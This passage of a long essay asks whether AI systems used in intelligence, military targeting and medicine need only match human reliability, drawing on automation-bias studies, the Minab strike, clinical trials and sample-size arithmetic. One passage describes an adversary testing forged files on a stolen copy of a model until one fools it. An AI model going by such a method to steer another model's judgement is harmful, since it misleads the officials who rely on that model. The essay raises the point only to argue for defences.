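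Developers can deliberately restore rougher signals that an answer may be wrong. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from an AI search tool. When the tool's answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. If every answer expressed doubt, readers would presumably learn to skip the phrase and the benefit would be lost.

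### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook what it did not flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated both tendencies in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students flew a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, the students who had it missed the problem 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

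Experience makes people less likely to follow a wrong suggestion from an AI system, but it doesn't prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

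Language models have a similar influence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors who saw sound advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 85 per cent for diagnosis, while those who saw advice with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73 per cent. These scores cover all six cases, so the bad advice probably lowered scores by more on the three cases with errors.

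Some of this reliance is reasonable. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time and the user 80 per cent, she will usually do better by accepting its answer. Reliance becomes a mistake when she overlooks a contradiction she could easily have noticed, as the students did with their gauges.

Keating calls the ship report an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though nobody has reported what the analyst did to check the chatbot's answer. The label fits the commanders less well, because they seem not to have known a machine was involved. They trusted a familiar kind of document, much as readers of the Iraq estimate trusted a judgement that rested on Curveball. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" who never asked where their data came from. She thinks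 AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the data's source.

### Outdated data: Minab and Belgrade

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a naval base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), shows that a wall had separated the school from the base since 2015.

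The rest of the story comes from the press, because the Pentagon had still not published its review in September. Lawmakers had demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, in The Decoder, summarises Los Angeles Times reporting that an American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database that the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It's unclear whether anyone used the optional procedure for verifying the intelligence behind a target.

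Reports disagree about AI's part in this. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps select targets. Investigators reportedly listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old images. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to American reports summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). In the same article, Palantir's spokesperson denies that the company is responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

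*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that other sources had blamed people from the start. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in choosing the school.

People have made a very similar mistake without AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that July that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency nearby. CIA officers knew its street address and estimated its position from the numbering of other streets, a method too crude for aiming bombs. The embassy had moved in 1996, but neither their maps nor the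 databases the military used to avoid such buildings showed it at its new site. Tenet said nobody who reviewed the target noticed either mistake. One intelligence officer did doubt the location and raised this by telephone, but the strike went ahead. China has never accepted that it was an accident.

In both cases, if the press accounts of Minab are right, somebody had reason to doubt the target, but the doubt didn't reach the people who could have stopped the strike. Repeated reviews missed the error because the reviewers all relied on the same outdated records.

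The Belgrade case suggests that the mistake in Minab could have happened without AI, though AI may still have made it more likely. People who expect software to flag old data have less reason to look for it themselves. Maven also helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets in a day, which must have left less time for each. But more time alone wouldn't have been enough to prevent the mistake. Tenet told Congress that the arms agency was the only target the CIA had proposed in the campaign, and CIA officers still got its location wrong.

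A check that uses different information is more likely to catch an error. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before making recommendations, according to Keating. Whether this would have saved the school depends on the new review's access to records outside the target database, such as the analyst's note from 2019.

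### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The result depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. When people were more accurate, combining them with the AI beat the people alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person usually made the results worse. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69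 per cent. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy when making decisions, and did better when creating something, such as a text or an image.

Some arithmetic explains why a good AI system is hard to improve on. Suppose it is right with probability a, and a person reviews its answers. She wrongly overrules a share x of its correct answers and successfully corrects a share y of its wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

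(1 − a)y − ax

If the system is right 90 per cent of the time and a reviewer overrules 5 per cent of its correct answers, she loses 4.5 percentage points of accuracy and must correct 45 per cent of its errors to break even. If the system is right 98 per cent of the time, she loses 4.9 points by overruling at the same rate, and correcting every error would recover only 2. She can avoid this by looking something up when she has doubts, instead of changing the answer because of them. Every mistake counts equally in these figures, but a review that prevents one war may be worth many small errors.

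Most experiments in Vaccaro's analysis used systems much weaker than today's, but newer studies have found the same pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues gave 70 American doctors difficult cases. Doctors with ordinary resources scored 75 per cent. Those who worked with a system based on GPT-4 scored 85 per cent if they saw its opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. The system alone scored 90 per cent.

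In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), three models that are now old, including GPT-4o, named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time when given a written medical case. Members of the public who discussed the same cases with those models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people without the models. Some left out important details, and others didn't take up a correct suggestion.

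Dividing the work between AI and people can succeed where simply showing people the AI's answer doesn't. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with about 106,000 women in which AI estimated the risk in each scan. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to guide them. They found 29 per cent more cancers than the usual pairs of readers, with 44 per cent less reading and no significant rise in false alarms. The AI isn't a language model, and its designers could train it on years of scans with known outcomes. An intelligence agency that wanted to send only its riskiest drafts to a second reader would need a similar record of which drafts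 had turned out to be wrong.

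## Is matching human reliability enough?

The parity standard is the view that an organisation may use an AI system for a task once the system is as reliable as the people who now do it. Its defenders argue that if the organisation rejects the system, a person still has to do the task. A minister who wants to know whether a neighbouring country is about to attack will get an answer from a human analyst instead, with human biases, noise and career worries. If the system would have been wrong less often, rejecting it means more wrong answers. Few people will notice, because nobody holds an inquiry into an agency's decision not to use a tool.

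Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired Israeli general, made a version of this argument in *The impossible standard we're setting for artificial intelligence*, published in The Jerusalem Post in November 2026. He writes that people, who are usually the alternative to AI, get tired and angry, hide their mistakes and sometimes act dishonestly. He compares AI to cars, which society accepted despite the deaths they cause and kept making safer. Ben-Israel would still limit what AI agents can access, monitor them and establish who is responsible when something goes wrong, but he rejects the demand for proof that AI will never cause harm. Someone can reject that demand and still require AI to be more reliable than people.

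### Formulas against experts

The best evidence for the parity standard comes from a 1928 study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. He scored each one by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in the offender's favour. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

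In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons. After a later correction to one study, the formula had done at least as well as the experts in all of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Grove and four colleagues published the full analysis in 2000. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies and the experts in 8, with little difference in the other 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less.

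Grove and Meehl argue that averages apply even to a unique case, though experts often say they don't. In their example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette and lets him choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five. The prisoner would be foolish to think the choice doesn't matter just because he will play only once.

Experts have a better argument in what psychologists call the broken-leg case. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, and then you learn that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. You should ignore the formula. But experts make exceptions like this too often. Suppose an expert and a formula make yes-or-no predictions about 100 people and disagree about 20. Exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement, so the expert would have the better overall record if she were right in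 more than ten. Experts rarely have the better record, so Grove and Meehl conclude that experts' overrides tend to be wrong. They allow that some disagreements come from experts' inconsistency rather than from deliberate overrides, so a few well-chosen overrides might still help.

This record supports language models only indirectly. Statisticians can build a parole formula from thousands of similar cases with known outcomes, which nobody has for secret weapons programmes. Formulas also do well partly because they always give the same answer to the same inputs, and language models don't. The lesson that still applies is to choose between methods by their track records rather than by how confident the experts feel.

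### The price of waiting

Delaying a system until it is nearly perfect can lead to more deaths. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 per cent safer than the average driver, and are about 90 per cent safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and save 580,000. An early start saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios they examined.

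The cars in the early scenario are better than human drivers, not just equal to them, and they improve partly because developers learn from the additional driving. An intelligence agency may never find out that a report was wrong, so it would learn less from an early start. Kalra also thought the cars should probably be introduced when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because one crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry.

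In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though the model was more accurate than the human forecaster in all five experiments. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of air passengers. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's (usually their own) would decide their bonus. Of the 741 people who first saw both sets of forecasts beside the right answers, 83 per cent saw the model do better. Seeing the person's larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

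These people trusted a machine too little, the opposite of automation bias. Feedback may explain the difference. Dietvorst's participants learned the right answer after each practice forecast, so they saw every error the model made. A minister seldom gets such feedback on a report, and might trust a model too much until its first public failure and too little afterwards.

Defenders of parity see another double standard in demands that AI be explainable. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People often act on hunches and supply the reasons afterwards, as they did in the experiment with swapped photographs. An article in *The Psychologist* describes a related argument, that society might be worse off if algorithms faced stricter transparency rules than less accurate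 people do. The article accepts this but adds that the algorithm must first be shown to be more accurate.

### When the errors are unlike a person's

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human decisions are opaque but thinks their opacity is safer than that of AI. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so they work in similar ways. AI systems change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different goals. Nobody can say exactly how a manager reaches a decision, but people know from long experience roughly what managers do. Hill therefore wants more transparency from AI than from people, and would distrust people just as much if they varied as AI systems do.

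Hill probably exaggerates both how uniform people are and how varied AI systems are. Insurance underwriters disagreed with each other far more than executives expected, and language models from different developers often give the same wrong answers. But Hill's argument depends mainly on people being worse at predicting a model's mistakes than each other's, and the evidence favours that claim.

One danger of unfamiliar errors is that a few of them may be much worse than anything a person would do. In the invented example below, an analyst and a model each make 50 errors in 1,000 judgements, and a grave error does as much harm as 100 minor ones:

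| | Analyst | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49 | 40 |
| Grave errors | 1 | 10 |
| All errors | 50 | 50 |
| Total harm, in minor errors | 149 | 1,040 |

The model does about seven times as much harm with the same error rate. A defender of parity can reply that we should compare harm instead of counting errors, and that the comparison won't always favour people. In the Metaculus tournament, for example, the professional forecasters seemed to make fewer but larger mistakes. The reply seems good in principle, but grave errors are so rare that most tests will contain very few.

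Strange errors are also harder to catch, so more mistakes can reach the minister from a model than from an equally accurate analyst. The best answer is to add checks that suit a model, such as repeating the question in a new conversation and having software look up every reference. Some of a model's errors might then be easier to catch than a person's. But these checks only help if somebody runs them, and the officials who planned to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know they were needed.

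Strange errors can also make people trust a model less than they should. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged accuracy to be lower after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. This makes sense when judging a person, who would probably fail at harder tasks too, but it is less reliable for a model, whose failures on easy questions can be isolated, as Kelly and colleagues found.

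### A perfect copy of an analyst

If a model made the same mistakes as an agency's best analyst, on the same questions and with the same confidence, its errors would be no more serious or strange than hers. There would still be reasons to hesitate before using it in her place.

The analyst works at one desk, but the agency could run the model at a hundred. Any mistake it shared with her would then be repeated at every desk, with no independent opinion to contradict it. Two women interviewed for a Swedish study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, had a similar worry. They said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, but that the systematic errors of an AI system could be catastrophic. The obvious reply is that this risk justifies limiting how many desks use the same model, but not excluding it from all of them.

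A foreign intelligence service that obtains a copy of the model can privately test a deception on it a thousand times and see how it responds, which it can't do with a human analyst. Suppose each forged file has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of fooling the model. After 3,000 attempts, the service has a 95 per cent chance of having found at least one that works (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and it will use that one. The model would still be right about 99.9 per cent of forgeries that hadn't been tested on it beforehand.

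Adversaries can also test deceptions on people. In the Second World War, the British controlled Germany's spies in Britain and read German messages to see which lies had worked. That took years, whereas an adversary can run thousands of questions through a model in a day. An agency can make this testing harder by keeping its model secret, replacing it often and checking its conclusions against sources the adversary doesn't control. Secrecy alone is weak protection, because a deception that works on a public model may also work on a private one that shares its errors.

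**Accountability.** An agency can question an analyst about her report and retrain or dismiss her if it was careless, which gives her a reason to take care. A model lacks this incentive because it has no career to lose. The usual solution is to make a person answer for its work. *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* found that 71 per cent of patients thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI. That is reasonable if the doctor has time to check the result. Someone who must approve hundreds of reports a day will take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance to prevent. Responsibility should then also fall on the officials who designed the job that way, and on the developer if it hid a known fault.

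Human accountability doesn't always improve analysis. An analyst who fears dismissal may check her sources, but she can also end up telling the minister what he wants to hear. The two CIA analysts who lost their positions over Curveball had been right about him. But accountability has a purpose besides accuracy. People harmed by a mistaken air strike may want somebody to answer for it even if the military's error rate was low, and a more accurate model wouldn't meet that demand.

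When analysis costs less, agencies produce more of it. Suppose an agency's analysts write 1,000 reports a year, of which 5 per cent are wrong. If an equally reliable model lets the agency produce 20,000 a year, the number of wrong reports rises from 50 to 1,000. But the number of sound reports also rises, from 950 to 19,000, and officials without a report might have guessed. At this error rate, an extra report is worth having unless a wrong one does more than 19 times as much harm as a sound one does good (0.95 / 0.05).

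But the agency presumably answered its most important questions first, so each extra report will tend to do less good. Each report will also get less review. If colleagues used to spend two hours reviewing each one and their total review time stays the same, they will now have six minutes.

Keating gives a military example, reported by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. In the early days of the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified people as Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, a list of 1,000 people would include 100 mistakes. A human analyst with the same error rate would take far longer to produce the list.

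### Demanding more than parity

A test that compares one model with one analyst doesn't measure the harm from repetition, rehearsal and volume. If the model will run at a hundred desks or produce twenty times as many reports, it may have to be more accurate than the analyst in the test just to do no more harm than she does. Requiring higher accuracy from AI can therefore be consistent with setting the same limit on total harm for both. How much more accurate the model must be depends on its use, and a model that helps one analyst with a few reports may not need to be more accurate than she is.

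Many people demand more from AI, though not always for this reason. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a Copenhagen hospital where a new AI system for diagnosing knee arthritis got its first patient wrong. The researchers then asked the radiology department, including its secretaries, what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The average answers from 44 staff were 11.3 per cent for people and 6.8 per cent for AI. (The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted 80 per cent from the AI.) In earlier tests against experts, people had been wrong 10 to 14 per cent of the time and this AI system 13 per cent. So the staff would have rejected the AI for an error rate close to the one they accepted from colleagues.

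Other clinicians disagree about where to set the standard. In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, 48 per cent of cardiologists would accept AI comparable to the average clinician, 28 per cent wanted it to be at least as good as an expert, and 7 per cent wanted it to be better than an expert. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* reports that 30.3 per cent of Australian dermatologists said AI must match the best dermatologist's error rate before anyone uses it to support diagnosis.

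*A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, an older study of eye, skin and radiology specialists, found that 64.1 per cent wanted AI to be better than the average specialist when used for screening, and 80.1 per cent wanted this when it advises specialists on a diagnosis. It is reasonable to demand more of an advisory system, because a specialist has little to gain from advice that is no better than her own judgement, and reading it takes time.

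The public often agrees that matching human reliability isn't enough. Respondents in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* wanted evidence that AI is more accurate than people, not just as accurate. The Swedish women accepted far more mistakes from radiologists than from AI because they felt that making mistakes is human. It's understandable to forgive a radiologist for that reason, but it's a weak reason to prefer one who misses more cancers.

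People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, some patients with this eye disease wrote that nobody should use AI at all. But when patients ranked arrangements, they cared much more about the error rate and having a second reader than about whether a person or AI made the decision. The stakes matter too. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports that people want significantly higher accuracy from AI at work than in their personal lives. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, so ministers and intelligence officers may want something different.

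Anyone who requires AI to match or beat people must also specify which people. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) discusses this problem for the accuracy requirement in the EU's AI Act. Developers have to decide whether to compare a system with the average person or the best one, whether it must pass for every group, and how to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. These are partly choices about values, so more data can't settle them. The answer may also differ between offices. An agency that replaces its best analyst with an average system loses accuracy, but an embassy with no analyst might gain from a below-average one, provided its staff know how often the system is wrong.

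### Uses barred at any accuracy

Some people would keep AI out of certain decisions however accurate it became. In a joint statement in 2024, the United States and China said that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating links this view to Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In 1983, a computerised warning system indicated an American missile launch. Petrov correctly believed that it was a false alarm and chose not to alert his superiors.

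Petrov's one success doesn't prove that people should overrule computers. By Grove and Meehl's reasoning, we would need to know how often officers like him would dismiss a real attack. But acting on a false alarm is the worse mistake because it could start a nuclear war, while dismissing a real attack would delay retaliation, which couldn't stop the missiles already in the air. An officer who dismisses too many alarms could therefore be safer than a system that makes fewer mistakes overall but treats more false alarms as real.

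Engineers could try to build the same reluctance into a machine. They couldn't test it on real nuclear missile attacks, though, because there have never been any. A promise to allow AI once it proves as reliable as people would therefore mean little here, because nobody could show that it was.

Another argument for a ban doesn't depend on accuracy. On this view, a decision to kill requires someone who can understand what it means, refuse to kill, and answer for the decision afterwards. A supporter of parity would reply that people would die from avoidable human errors because of this principle. The disagreement is about what we owe the people a decision affects, so better test results wouldn't end it.

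A ban on AI decisions also doesn't cover AI analysis. People made the plans to board the Chinese ship, and Keating uses the case to show how little protection a human decision-maker offers if the intelligence is false. Extending the ban to intelligence analysis would address this problem, but it would deprive decision-makers of any analysis that AI does better than people do.

### Comparing whole systems

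An agency usually chooses between ways of organising the work, each with its own people, tools and review, rather than between a model and an analyst working alone. The minister cares how many serious errors get through the whole process and how quickly sound reports arrive. The Swedish breast-screening trial compared two ways of organising the work, so it did not have to establish whether the AI was as good as a radiologist.

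This approach also suits what many patients want. Of the 518 people surveyed in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, 71 per cent preferred AI as a second reader, and only 4 per cent were comfortable with AI reading their scans alone. If AI found something abnormal, 89 per cent of those who answered would want a radiologist to review it before a further examination, while 51 per cent would want AI to review a radiologist's abnormal finding. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, which summarises recent surveys, also reports that the public welcomes AI as support but wants a doctor to supervise the final decision.

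Giving people some control over an AI system's answers can also make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. But a reviewer who often overrules a good system can make its results worse, so the arrangement people like best isn't always the most accurate. Limiting how far reviewers can change the answers might reduce that damage while keeping them willing to use the system.

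Comparing whole systems also has a weakness, because the system may change after the test. A model might pass because two experienced analysts check every report, and the agency might then cut one of them to save money. The remaining analyst's skills may also fade. Junior analysts learn to recognise a bad draft partly by writing bad drafts, so if a model writes every draft, reviewers in 2036 may catch fewer errors than reviewers in 2026. The agency would need to repeat the comparison whenever the staff or the model changed.

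A standard based on human reliability would also need a reliable way to compare AI systems with people. When Kalra and Groves published their work on driverless cars in 2017, there was no accepted method to show that a car was safer than a human driver. Kalra wanted to know how anyone could tell whether the cars were safer before they were in wide use.

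## What it would take to show that AI matches people

To test whether an AI system is as reliable as people, researchers can give both the same work and count their mistakes. They have to choose the people, the cases, the tools and the time limit, and decide how much each kind of mistake matters. These choices define a human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same task, so the same system can score above one reasonable baseline and below another.

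### Which people, with which tools

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) reports a test in which four emergency doctors in China diagnosed patients with chest pain. Their rates of dangerous missed diagnoses ranged from 25.6 to 50 per cent. A model with a rate of 40 per cent would be safer than the doctor with the highest rate and much more dangerous than the doctor with the lowest. The doctors were working in an unfamiliar test environment, so they may do better in their own hospitals.

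Researchers set the standard at very different levels. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That makes sense for tracking AI's general abilities, but a minister who needs to know whether a neighbouring country is about to attack asks trained analysts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI designs experiments, is much stricter. At least two experts attempt each task after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, and only the best attempt counts. For an intelligence agency, the most useful baseline is probably the finished report, reviewed by colleagues, because that is what the minister gets now.

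In a fair comparison, people's tools and time matter as much as their expertise. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a system built on OpenAI's o3 correctly diagnosed 85.5 per cent of 304 difficult published cases. Twenty-one doctors averaged 19.9 per cent on the 56 most recent ones. All were generalists, and the researchers sensibly barred them from search engines and other online sources because the answers were on the web, but a generalist with such a patient would normally look things up or call a specialist. The system clearly beat generalists working alone from memory. It might have beaten better-equipped doctors too, but these figures can't show by how much.

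A study can have a good design and still test too few people. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on real cases from a Boston emergency department. Two senior doctors diagnosed the same cases, and two others scored the answers without knowing which came from AI. *Science* published a later version in 2026. According to epocrates, a medical information service, the model was right or nearly right at the first assessment in 67.1 per cent of 76 cases, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the doctors. The model beat the better doctor by only nine cases, and another pair of doctors could have done noticeably better or worse.

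*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* objects that text-only comparisons favor AI over doctors, because doctors normally see and examine their patients. The objection applies less to intelligence analysts, who do much of their work by reading reports.

Whether AI appears to match people can depend on the form in which each gives its answers. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a ChatGPT model and two intensive care specialists predicted which patients would develop a dangerous complication after bleeding around the brain. The model gave probabilities, while the specialists chose from four categories. The model met the standard for being no worse than the specialists in all three phases of care, but when the researchers converted its probabilities to the same four categories, it no longer met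 that standard in the first phase. The model also gave false reassurance less often, but this reflected a general tendency to rate patients as high-risk, which can reduce missed cases without making predictions more accurate overall.

Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to compare people and AI reliably. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human and AI tests. A reader who had this information about the 21 generalists would be less likely to mistake their performance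 for the best that medicine can achieve.

### A sound baseline from breast screening

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these problems. The researchers ran Google's mammography system, which is not a language model, on the scans of 115,973 women from five British screening services. Two people had already read each scan as part of their ordinary work, and a panel had settled disagreements. The researchers checked which women had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. They chose in advance to compare the AI mainly with the first reader, and required it to be no more than 5 percentage points worse at either finding cancer or clearing healthy women.

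| | AI (%) | First reader (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer whom the reader flagged | 54.1 | 43.7 |
| Women without cancer whom the reader cleared | 94.3 | 95.2 |

The AI also found more cancers than the second reader did, or than the two readers did in their final joint decision. The first row looks low because it includes cancers that doctors found only later, some of which may not have been visible on the original scan. The AI flagged 91.3 per cent of the cancers found at the original screening.

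Whether the AI was better overall depends on how much each kind of error matters. It flagged about 210 more of the 2,001 women with cancer, but also about 1,000 more of the 113,972 women without it, or roughly five extra false alarms for each extra cancer. Most people would probably accept that, but the 5-point margin would have allowed about 5,700 extra false alarms, which a screening service might not have the staff to handle.

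The study had some weaknesses. Google Research employees helped write it, and it left out women without a follow-up result, who may include some who struggle to attend screening. But it compared the AI with working professionals on ordinary cases, using outcomes that neither side could influence much, which few tests of language models come close to doing.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose an agency wants to be 95 per cent confident that a model makes a grave error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 judgements. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* judgements in a row without a grave error would be 0.999ⁿ. The agency needs enough judgements to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

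n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

If the model makes one grave error during the test, the agency needs about 4,700 judgements instead of 3,000. A good model can also easily fail the test. One that makes a grave error once in 2,000 judgements has a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 without one.

Comparing the model with people usually takes more cases, because both error rates are uncertain. The usual method is a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the model is worse than people by more than some margin, d. If people's error rate is p₁ and the model's is p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is about

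n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The value 1.645 means that a model worse than people by exactly the margin has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The value 0.842 means that a model as good as people has an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the model and people are both wrong 5 per cent of the time and the margin is one percentage point, n is about 5,900.

Other claims need very different numbers:

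| Claim | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| The model errs less than 1 time in 100 | 300, with no errors |
| The model errs less than 1 time in 1,000 | 3,000, with no errors |
| The model is at most 5 points worse than people who err 5% of the time | 235 per group |
| The model is at most 1 point worse than those people | 5,900 per group |
| The model is at most half a point worse than those people | 23,500 per group |
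| The model makes grave errors at most twice as often as people who make them 1 time in 1,000 | 12,400 per group |

The test needs only 235 cases because it proves so little. A model 5 points worse than these people would make twice as many errors.

Large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) calculated that 35 doctors per group would be enough to detect a 16-point improvement in diagnosis from AI assistance. Under the same assumptions, detecting a one-point improvement would take about 9,000 per group.

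An agency can save effort by giving the model and its analysts the same cases. It then needs about 5,900 cases in total if their errors are unrelated, and fewer if they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, about 3,700 are enough if both are wrong on the same 2 per cent of cases. Models that share people's errors are therefore the easiest to prove equal to people, but they are also the least useful as a second opinion.

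Even a large trial may not settle whether AI makes a difference. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without advice from a language model. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of those whose clinicians had the advice and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the advice led to between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

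That range rules out a large effect on treatment failure. Only 31 patients died or were admitted to hospital, too few for a proper comparison. Detecting a modest difference in these outcomes would require more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

### When nobody can mark the answers

A biopsy can show whether a woman has cancer before treatment removes it. Intelligence agencies rarely have such a decisive test. The 2002 estimate on Iraq could be checked conclusively only because the United States invaded and a survey group searched the country. If analysts had said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and there had been no war, it might have been impossible to check. Other answers stay secret for decades, by which time any model that gave a judgement will be obsolete. Some are ambiguous even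 when everything is public. If a militia fires rockets across the border, people may disagree about whether the neighbouring country has attacked.

Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Suppose an analyst warns of an attack, the minister moves troops to the border, and no attack comes. Either the analyst was wrong or the warning worked. This can bias a comparison with AI in the model's favour, even in a careful trial that keeps the model's answers from the minister. If the analyst correctly warns of an attack, the model predicts no attack, and the warning deters the enemy, the trial will score the analyst as wrong and the model as right. If only the model predicts the attack, nobody acts on its answer, so the attack goes ahead and the model gets full credit.

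Even where outcomes are clear, they accumulate slowly. Mandel and Barnes had 1,514 scored forecasts from about six years of work by the Canadian unit, or roughly 250 a year. At that rate, collecting 5,900 forecasts would take more than 23 years.

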